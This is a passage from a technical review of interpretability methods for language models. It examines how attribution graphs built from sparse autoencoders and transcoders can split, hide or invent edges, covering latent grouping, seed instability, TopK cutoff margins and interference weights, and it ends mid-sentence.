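*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives some idea of how many weak nodes in real graphs are pieces of a larger mechanism. In the study, GPT-5 mini sorted the latents in 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B into groups with related meanings. Given only the 50 most influential latents in each graph, it put an average of 27 into 7 groups. Given the whole pruned graph, it grouped 208 latents but formed only 8 groups, so most of the weaker latents joined groups that already existed. This result is partly built into the procedure, because the instructions discouraged new groups after the first 50 latents. The groups may also combine similar latents from different layers, which isn't splitting in the strict sense.

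The same researchers tested 100 two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They pruned these graphs to 40% of the influence, leaving roughly 40 to 80 nodes in each. The intermediate step, Texas in this example, still had at least one latent in 99 of the 100 graphs. So pruning rarely removes every piece of a mechanism, at least on an easy task, but this count doesn't measure how much of the step's influence pruning removes.

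### Averaging over many prompts

In the pruning example, all six latents were active at once. The "during" latents suggest another pattern, in which different latents fire on different prompts. This pattern doesn't weaken the mechanism's edges in a graph of a single prompt, but it does in a sparse feature circuit, which averages effects over a whole task.

Suppose the task has six equally common kinds of prompt, and a different latent handles each kind. Each latent has an effect of 0.30 on its own prompts and none on the others, so its average effect is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05. If the researchers discard every node with an average effect below 0.10, they lose all six latents. A single latent for the whole mechanism would have an average effect of 0.30, so they would keep it.

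The loss is worse than in the pruning example because none of the mechanism remains, even though on each prompt one of its latents had a large effect. A threshold of 0.05 would bring the six latents back, but it would also include every node with a weak effect on all the prompts. The faithfulness score of Marks and colleagues should show that something is missing, because the circuit alone would no longer reproduce the behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the missing part was a single mechanism.

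### Grouping latents into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a smaller dictionary would split concepts less but would also capture less of the model's computation. Without a dictionary that keeps several levels of generality, researchers usually group related latents by hand. Ameisen and colleagues do this in a graph of how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one box, called a supernode.

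To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they take each latent in the target group and add up its incoming edges from the source group. They then average these sums over the target group, giving more weight to latents that receive more of their input from outside it. Suppose one target latent gets 0.9 of its input from outside its group, including 0.6 from the source group. Another gets 0.3 from outside, including 0.2 from the source group. The edge is then

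(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5

A plain average would be 0.4. The weighting keeps latents that mostly amplify one another from diluting the edge.

This formula adds over the source latents and averages over the target latents, which turns the 36 weak edges back into one strong edge. However, it can only use latents that are still in the graph, and researchers usually group latents after pruning. In the pruning example, the supernode would then contain two of the six latents and 0.10 of the influence instead of 0.30.

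Grouping can also hide differences between latents. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers kept it because it shares the aspect relevant to this prompt, but the supernode's label omits its other meaning. They acknowledge that manual grouping probably loses information.

Conversely, a supernode can create a path that doesn't exist. Suppose node A supplies all the input to latent u, node B supplies all the input to latent v, and only v affects node C. A then has no influence on C. If u and v are grouped, the formula gives an edge of 0.5 from A to the group, and the group has an edge to C. The simplified graph therefore shows a path from A to C, though neither latent connects them. If the model itself keeps u and v separate, that path is spurious, even though every edge between individual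 latents was correct.

Researchers can check such a path by suppressing one supernode in the model and measuring the others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Digital" or "Analytics" supernode, activity fell in a later supernode that promotes words starting with "DA", as expected from the graph. But they usually changed several latents at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so they describe this validation as very coarse. Multiplying the "say _A" supernode's activation by −1 had little effect on the output, partly because that supernode contains one latent while "say D_" contains six. The effect appeared when they multiplied the activation by −5. A concept split into more latents can therefore look more important in such a test merely because its supernode has more members.

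### Automatic grouping

Grouping the latents of a full graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by their decoder directions or their edges, but found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Several papers from 2026 return to the problem, and some test their groups by intervening on the model.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did the most thorough of these tests, on Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. They ran the model on four or five short sentences about the concepts in a prompt and recorded where each latent fired most strongly. Fixed rules then assigned the latents to supernodes. For example, a latent that always peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" supernode, and a later one that peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin" joins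 "say Austin". For the Dallas question, the rules put 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, while a human annotation of the same prompt has only 21 latents in five. The automatic supernodes carry 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for the human ones.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents grouped under one state and amplified those grouped under another, then checked whether the model named the other state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random sets of latents of the same size from the same layers succeeded for 0.7%, and sets chosen for their high influence in the graph succeeded for 4.2%. For each pair, they tried different combinations of groups and different strengths and counted the best result. This inflates the 72.8% figure, though the controls also benefited from a search over strengths.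 When Dallas was the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human groups for 38.

The method did less well on some other kinds of question, succeeding for 78% of pairs when the model had to name a character's author, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. All of these are two-step recall questions tested on one model, and the researchers didn't compare their rules with another automatic method.

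In their control experiments, suppressing random latents lowered the original answer's probability more than suppressing the labelled groups did in three of the four subject areas. So if suppressing a group makes the right answer less likely, that is weak evidence that the group's label is correct. Patel and colleagues rely partly on this kind of evidence. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 two-step questions, and suppressing it made the correct answer less likely. Doubling its activation made the correct answer more likely, which is better evidence because random damage would seldom do that.

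*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons instead of dictionary latents, which shows that a mechanism can be split over many units even without a dictionary. It requires the neurons in a group to be similar both in the input tokens that drive them and in the output tokens they promote. Similar inputs aren't enough because neurons that share them often push the output in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel when someone changes the whole group. With standard clustering methods, 10–22% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects, compared with 0.1% or less for *ADAG*'s method.

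They then set each group's activations to zero in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, most groups had little effect alone, but removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The labels were less reliable on a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. Removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" would presumably make harmful answers more common, but it lowered their rate from 28% to 0%. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%. Both groups clearly affect the model, but a reader who relied on their labels would misread the edges leading from them.

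These experiments measure the effect of a group on the model's answer, so they are stronger evidence for the groups than for the edges between them. They also group latents within a graph, so they can't recover a mechanism that averaging has already removed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) takes a step toward solving this by grouping latents that repeatedly fall into the same supernode across circuits for similar tasks. In circuits for continuing number sequences, it found one group that detects an opening bracket and another that detects repeated context. If researchers formed such groups before averaging, the six latents in the earlier example would have a combined average effect of 0.30 and pass the threshold.

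### When splitting does no harm

Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself. If all the active pieces survive pruning and their labels make the connection obvious, as with "l" and "L", a reader can add up their edges. Two latents are more useful than one for studying how the model handles capital letters.

The finer distinction matters for addition. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. A supernode labelled "addition" would combine the two paths and hide the difference between them. Patel and colleagues had this problem with arithmetic, where their method's automatic labels were too coarse to capture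 the known structure.

Whether to merge two latents therefore depends on whether the model itself distinguishes between them. Suppressing each one separately on a prompt can help show this. If the later nodes respond in the same way, the distinction probably comes from the dictionary, and merging the latents loses little on that prompt. If the later nodes respond differently, as they did for the digits and the size of a sum, the latents should stay separate.

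## Do dictionaries trained from different seeds give the same graph?

Another way to find out which distinctions come from the dictionary is to train it again with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If two dictionaries trained on the same model and data give different graphs, the model can't be the reason for the difference.

Most research on seeds compares latents rather than graphs. It has found that dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different latents, an effect known as seed instability. This doesn't show whether the graphs conflict, because two different sets of latents might describe the same influences.

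### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 of one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 of another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

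"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two SAEs of about 33,000 latents each, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, yet they shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was about 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

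Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. So a clear label does not mean that a latent would reappear if the dictionary were retrained with a different seed.

Overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in SAEs with more latents and in TopK SAEs with a larger K, and more overlap after longer training. They also found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found less overlap in larger SAEs. Between two SAEs with 512 latents each, 91.8% of latents had a match, compared with 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. Size may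 not explain all of the last drop, because the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

These trends suggest that absorption isn't the main reason for seed instability. When more latents are active, absorption becomes rarer but seed overlap gets worse. Longer training increases absorption but improves overlap. Only increasing the total number of latents makes both problems worse. Paulo and Belrose make this argument and add that they found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the usual test was designed for the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLP outputs.

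### Unstable latents and the space they share

A comparison of two SAEs only shows whether a latent reappeared once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers looked in the other 95 for a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it:

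reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match / 95

They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is 0.05 or less. The average rate was about 0.75. Between 45% and 52% of latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable, depending on the table in the paper. These latents look more stable than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the SAEs here were smaller and the rule ignores the encoder direction.

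Longer training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3% in one case), but they reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance compared with the TopK SAE's 89%.

On average, unstable latents affect the model less than stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and had only a modest effect on the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. Pruning would therefore probably discard many edges from unstable latents.

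Averages over ordinary text may not hold for a particular prompt, because unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. Automatic labels contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often had labels about phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar expressions. A graph of a spelling task, like those used to study absorption, could therefore contain more unstable latents than a graph of a geography question.

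Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence that SAEs trained from different seeds find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. Unstable latents may therefore reflect something in the model rather than accidents of training. Their decoder directions effectively cover 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main dimensions covered by one SAE's unstable latents also account for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as they account for its own.

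This evidence is weaker than the word "subspace" may suggest, because two regions that each span well over 400 of 768 dimensions would overlap by chance. But the researchers also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions, and it worked about equally well on another SAE, so the regions do seem to have something in common beyond their size.

The researchers showed with artificial data that this explanation can work. They placed 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of SAEs, although together these latents covered a similar subspace each time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

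A small example shows how dividing the same space differently affects a graph. Dictionary A has three latents that write (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dictionary B has three that write (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same three dimensions. But no latent in A has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in B, so by the 0.7 rule the dictionaries share no latents.

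On the activation (3, 3, 0), A's latents fire at 3, 3 and 0, and B's fire at 4, 1 and 1. Both reconstruct the activation exactly. If the output reads only the first coordinate, the edges to it are:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dictionary B | 2.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 3 |

A's graph has one edge and B's has three, none of which starts from a latent like the one in A. Someone looking for A's edge in B's graph would report it missing, although the model's influence on the output is the same.

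### Latents near the cutoff

In the example, both graphs can use every latent. A real graph includes only the active latents, and which ones are active can depend on very small differences. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this for graphs between SAEs at consecutive layers. It is a single-author preprint that covers only two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, but it is the most direct evidence on how the seed affects graphs.

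A latent's score is the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, plus its offset. A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest scores, and the lowest of these is the cutoff. A latent's margin is the distance its own score would have to move before the latent switched on or off. In symbols, if the latents' scores are p and the ranked scores are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, then

margin of an active latent = p − θₖ₊₁

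margin of an inactive latent = p − θₖ

where k stands for K and the top K scores are assumed to be positive. The margin is positive for active latents and negative for inactive ones. (If an active latent's nearest competitor has a negative score, the latent only switches off at zero.)

Suppose K is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0. The third latent has a margin of 0.1 and the fourth has a margin of −0.1. Suppose setting a latent in the previous layer to zero lowers the third latent's score by 0.2, to 1.9. The fourth latent takes its place in the top three, so the third latent's activation drops from 2.1 to 0 and the fourth's rises from 0 to 2.0.

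An ordinary attribution graph doesn't predict this because it keeps the set of active latents fixed. It predicts that the third latent will fall to 1.9 and the fourth will stay at 0. Li measures such mistakes by dividing the size of the error in the predicted change by the size of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. The ordinary graph scores 0.95 in this example.

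On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting a single active latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Reducing the latent by only 10% did so in 19–25% of cases. When the set of active latents changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the total squared change in activations.

In an SAE that keeps every positive score, latents rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. In the one such pair that Li tested, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change. JumpReLU latents do jump at their thresholds, but none of the pairs used them.

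Li proposes a correction called the margin graph, which adds the predicted change to the score of every latent, active or not, and then picks the top K again. In the example, it correctly predicts that the fourth latent will replace the third. On the Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4, it reduced the median error after zeroing one latent from 0.739 to 0.121. The remaining error comes from the model's layer, which isn't perfectly linear. However, for the 48 interventions Li timed at each token, running the layer again on a graphics processor was about 3.5 times as fast as using the margin graph and gave the exact answer.

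### Better predictions of latents, worse predictions of the model

Li tested whether a graph that predicts the latents better also predicts the model's output better, using subject-verb agreement and the same pair of SAEs. Li set one latent at layer 3 to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for the right verb form. Li then put the layer 4 latent activations that each graph predicted into the model instead, and measured the change again.

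The margin graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than that baseline, and the ordinary graph removed less than half of its error.

The reason is the SAE's reconstruction error ε. In the earlier example, the third latent stops adding a vector of length 2.1 to the reconstruction, and the fourth starts adding one of length 2.0. If their decoder directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 2.9. But the model's own activation may have moved only slightly, just enough to lower one score by 0.2. Since the activation equals the reconstruction plus ε, ε must change by nearly the opposite of the reconstruction's change.

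Li's test held ε fixed, so the model received the jump without the change in ε that normally cancels it. In the public TopK SAEs, the vectors that latents added or removed by switching on or off were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation. Latents that switched on accounted for only 8% of the effect on the verb. So when a latent crosses the cutoff, most of the change may be in the dictionary rather than the model.

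This also affects paths with more than one edge. Li predicted the latents two layers later by passing the change through the latents in the middle layer. The error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It was still 0.996 when Li used the exact latent activations in the middle layer, but only 0.053 when Li passed the change through the residual stream and used the SAE only at the end. A chain of edges between latents can therefore lose nearly all of an influence that the model passes on, unless the graph also accounts for the changes in ε.

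The tests cover one task and one pair of SAEs, and inactive latents may still matter. Suppressed latents, for example, can be part of how the model works. But the tests show why two graphs could differ in many latents and still give similar explanations of the model.

### Carrying a graph from one seed to another

No public release includes a second seed for the SAEs Li studied, so Li trained six pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 32 of them active per token. Li wanted to know how much of one seed's graph could be worked out from another's.

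Let D hold the decoder directions at layer 3 and E the encoder directions at layer 4. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the model's activation at layer 3 changes its activation at layer 4. The edges, before multiplying by the activations of the source latents, are then

W = E J D

J depends on the model and not on the dictionary, so it is the same for both seeds. If each decoder direction of seed A is a linear combination of those of seed B, then D_A = D_B M, where M holds the coefficients. If the same is true of the encoder directions, then E_A = N E_B. Substituting both into the formula gives W_A = N W_B M. Given M and N, the graph of seed B therefore determines the graph of seed A exactly, even if no latent in A matches any latent in B.

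Real dictionaries only satisfy these equations approximately. Li allowed each direction in A to be a combination of up to 32 directions in B, with no negative weights, and scored the result by

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors in the edges) / (sum of squared edges)

A score of 1 means the translated graph is perfect, and an empty graph would score 0. For comparison, Li also trained two SAE pairs that began with the same weights but received the training data in a different order.

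| What the translation uses | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| One latent in B for each latent in A, whole graph | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Combinations of latents in B, whole graph | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Combinations, A's active latents only, all of B's latents available | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Combinations, A's active latents only, B's active latents only | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Matching latents one to one recovers little of the graph. Only 20% of A's decoder directions could be expressed well enough by a single latent in B. Matching them to combinations of latents recovers much more, as expected if the seeds divide up the same space in different ways. Changing the order of the data had nearly as large an effect as changing the starting weights (last column), so the starting weights aren't the only cause of the differences.

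Combinations of up to 32 latents are very flexible, and that alone might explain some of their success. The score rose from about 0.25 with one latent to 0.46 with eight and 0.57 with 32, and it was still rising at that limit. However, random combinations with the same number of latents did worse in every comparison, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the match between the dictionaries.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 matters most to someone reading a graph, because a graph normally shows only active latents. The translation that scores 0.85 can use all of B's latents, including those that are inactive on the token. Removing the inactive ones loses almost half of what the translation recovered. An edge between two active latents in A may correspond to a combination of edges in B, some of which connect latents that fell below B's cutoff. B's graph then shows only part of that edge or none of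 it.

Li tested whether the lost part lies near the cutoff by adding B's silent latents back, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a tenth chosen at random. This supports the explanation, but a tenth of the silent latents is about 1,600, or 50 times the number that are active. Adding these 1,600 to the graph would recover many of the lost edges but make the graph impossible to read.

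An edge can therefore appear with one seed and be missing with another even though the model's influence is exactly the same. The experiment guarantees that the influence is the same by using an identical J in both graphs, so it doesn't test whether two dictionaries would ever lead to different conclusions about what the model does between the layers.

### The same mechanism or a different one?

Two graphs disagree over the basis if they split the same influence among different latents. They disagree over the mechanism if they imply that the model would respond differently to the same change. The graphs for dictionaries A and B in the earlier table disagree over the basis, since they give the same total, as they would for any other activation that both dictionaries reconstruct exactly.

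With transcoders, there is a greater risk that different seeds give graphs showing different mechanisms. An SAE graph like Li's uses the model's own computation between layers, whereas each transcoder learns its own substitute for the MLP, which may differ between seeds. Nobody seems to have repeated Li's graph comparison using transcoders or a larger model, so the available evidence concerns transcoder latents rather than graphs.

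Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. Transcoders with about 32,000 latents shared 9,800 of them (roughly 30%), while those with about a million shared only 22,000 (roughly 2%). Shared latents fire more often than the rest, but they accounted for only 30% of latent activations in the smaller transcoders and 14% in the largest. Unless pruning strongly favours shared latents, most nodes from this layer would have no counterpart in the other seed's graph.

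In the smaller transcoders, 7,600 of the 9,800 shared latents were copies of single MLP neurons, as were about half of the shared latents in the largest. In a separate study of public transcoders, such copies made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the model's layers for all but one of the transcoders tested. So the parts of a late-layer graph most likely to reappear with a different seed may be parts that a graph of neurons would also show.

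According to a further test, the other latents don't just describe the same computation in another way. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP and a public transcoder. The two patterns of change had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The neuron copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Their combined similarity should have been higher if they were just another basis for the MLP's computation.

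This is evidence of disagreement over the mechanism, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers tested only very small changes, and they used a different transcoder from the one in the seed comparison. They also sorted latents by whether they copy a neuron, not by whether they reappear across seeds. Some latents that don't copy a neuron do reappear, so the two groupings differ.

The seed may have so much influence because training can leave part of a latent's random starting direction in place. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of latents that didn't copy a neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents that ever fired had moved much further from where they began. The seed's influence may therefore depend heavily on the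 training method, as it does for SAEs.

Comparing directions only indirectly tests whether two latents do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this more directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent from the model, then separately removed its best match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pair passed when the matches were shuffled.

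Two latents can point in similar directions and still fail this test. At the layer where the SAE is attached, the error for a pair is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across image patches, and r is the second latent's overall activation strength relative to the first's. If two latents always fire together at the same strength, r and ρ are both 1. With c = 0.7, the error is still 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, more than twice the limit of 0.25. If they point in exactly the same direction but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1, as large as if the second latent did nothing. Li found that a decoder cosine of 0.96, together with an encoder cosine of 0.71, was a good guide to which pairs would pass. The 0.7 rule used in the other studies can therefore count latents as shared even though removing them has noticeably different effects.

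When an edge appears in one seed's graph but not in another's, researchers could subtract the vector that the source latent writes from the model's own activation and measure how much the target latent's score changes. This test doesn't use the second dictionary. If the score falls as the first graph predicts, the influence is probably split among other latents in the second graph or falls below that graph's cutoff. If the score doesn't change, the edge in the first graph is spurious.

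An edge that appears with every seed can still be spurious. Absorption comes from how concepts occur together and from the pressure for sparsity, neither of which changes with the seed. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could therefore all absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short" and produce the same spurious edge.

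## How can a false edge be recognised, and what else makes edges wrong?

Retraining the dictionary with different seeds can't expose an error that appears with every seed, so researchers also test edges by intervening on the model. Some edges pass this test whether or not they are correct, so it matters which response researchers measure. Absorption is only one source of false edges, and many edges are missing for reasons unrelated to distorted latents.

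### What an intervention tests

Suppose an attribution graph shows latent A exciting latent B, B exciting latent C, and C making the model more likely to produce the word X. To test this, researchers rerun the model on the same prompt with A set to zero or a negative value. They measure how far B, C and the probability of X fall.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effect on B is almost automatic. For example, the earlier "starts with S" latent fires at 3, writes (0.8, 0.6) and feeds a target that reads (0.5, 1). Setting the latent to zero removes (2.4, 1.8) from the residual stream, so the target's input falls by 2.4 × 0.5 + 1.8 × 1 = 3. This equals the edge weight because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the same applies to edges between tokens.

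The effects on C and X test the transcoder's description of the MLP at B's layer. The transcoder predicts that when B's input falls, this MLP will stop writing B's decoder direction. The MLP's actual output depends on the model's own neurons, which the transcoder may have approximated badly. If C and X respond as the graph predicts, the result supports the transcoder's description.

Cross-layer latents complicate the experiment. If A writes to layers 2 and 3, its effect on layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, so adding A's change at both layers would count that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, fix the MLP outputs there at their original values plus A's change, and let the model recompute only the layers after the range. A wider range includes more of what A writes but leaves fewer layers for observing knock-on effects. An effect that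 appears only at a large negative multiple, as with the "say _A" supernode, is better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size.

To test how well graphs predict these effects in general, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. For each pair of latents, they compared the source's influence on the target, summed over all paths in the graph, with the relative change in the target's activation when the source was ablated. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.72 on average. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model.

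This is fairly good agreement, but the comparison ignores signs, so a graph could show excitation where the model has inhibition without scoring lower. It also mixes indirect effects with direct ones that are almost certain to agree, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

In another test, the researchers applied the same intervention to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. With the 10-million-latent transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 one layer after the intervention. At a cosine of c, even the best rescaling of the replacement model's change leaves a share 1 − c² of the original model's squared change unexplained, which is 36% for a cosine of 0.8 and 64% for 0.6.

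The agreement got worse over further layers. The direction of the predicted change drifted gradually, but its size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the size errors arise because the replacement model lacks the rescaling that the original model applies to its activations. The graph's predictions are worst for long chains of edges, where the simple arithmetic no longer guarantees the result.

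Even when an intervention changes the output as expected, it doesn't test whether the latents are labelled correctly. Setting the "short" latent to zero confirms its edge to the letter S, even though the letter, not the word, is responsible for the effect. Exposing absorption requires changing the concept separately from the latent, as Chanin and colleagues did for the letter.

### Large weights between latents that never fire together

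The dot products in the edge weights, which Ameisen and colleagues call virtual weights, don't depend on the prompt. They can therefore be read alone, as one graph for all texts, but when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest ones for a latent that promotes names of games, many connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

The likely explanation is interference. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and two unrelated concepts may have a sizeable dot product.

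Suppose, for example, that a model represents five concepts as directions in two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. The next layer has one unit to read each concept, which adds an offset of −0.31 and sets negative values to zero. When only the first concept is present, with strength 1, its unit gets 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and its neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, so the weight of 0.31 between neighbours has no effect. That weight activates the unit of an absent concept only if both of the concept's neighbours are present, which gives the unit 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. If each concept is present in 2% of inputs, independently of the others, this happens in only 0.04% of them. The error is rare enough to do the model little harm, but someone reading the weights would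 see links between unrelated concepts.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network of this kind with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. Its task was to reproduce its input, so the only useful weights were those from each concept to itself. They trained it again from a different random seed and compared the two sets of weights. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

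This comparison requires retraining the model, not just the dictionary, so it isn't practical for a large language model. Olah and colleagues suggest deleting each weight and measuring the change in the model's loss, but this also takes too much compute for millions of latents. A simple rule such as ignoring small weights doesn't work well either. In a more realistic version of their network, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

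Real dictionaries show signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together. Some of these pairs might fire together on rarer text, so the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

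They propose weighting each connection by how the two latents behave on real text:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × E[source activation × target activation] / E[target activation]

where E is the average over many tokens. A virtual weight of 2 between latents that never fire together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.3 if the source averages 3 when the target fires at a constant strength. More of the game latent's top connections made sense after this adjustment. However, the method can't handle inhibition well. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two never fire together, and a real influence gets a weight of zero.

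*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer language model with 256 dimensions. The paper expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct route to the output promotes "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it. Its effect on the output probabilities is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

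Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone can't separate them. Filtering by effect on the output worked better. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Some weights with a large effect were still harmful, so this filter removes much but not all of the interference.

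A large weight can also mislead because another path cancels it. The same model has a latent that fires on line breaks, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. A second path through attention supplies nearly the opposite input, and the two add up to an almost constant offset. The large weights alone would wrongly suggest that the latent responds to where a token is. The weight from the line-break token, which a reader would look for, is among the weak ones.

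An attribution graph avoids most interference because it has edges only between latents that are active on the prompt. Olah and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying single prompts. Interference is mostly a danger in graphs meant to cover all texts, but it might also matter on unusual prompts that activate two latents that seldom occur together. The edge between them would represent a real influence on that prompt, but it would be a mistake to read it as something the model had learned to do.

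### The right output by a different mechanism

An edge can also be false even when both latents are active and the reconstruction is perfect, because the transcoder may have learned a different way to compute the MLP's output than the MLP uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an explicitly preliminary note, gives a simple example in which the true mechanism is known.

The "model" takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It computes each one separately:

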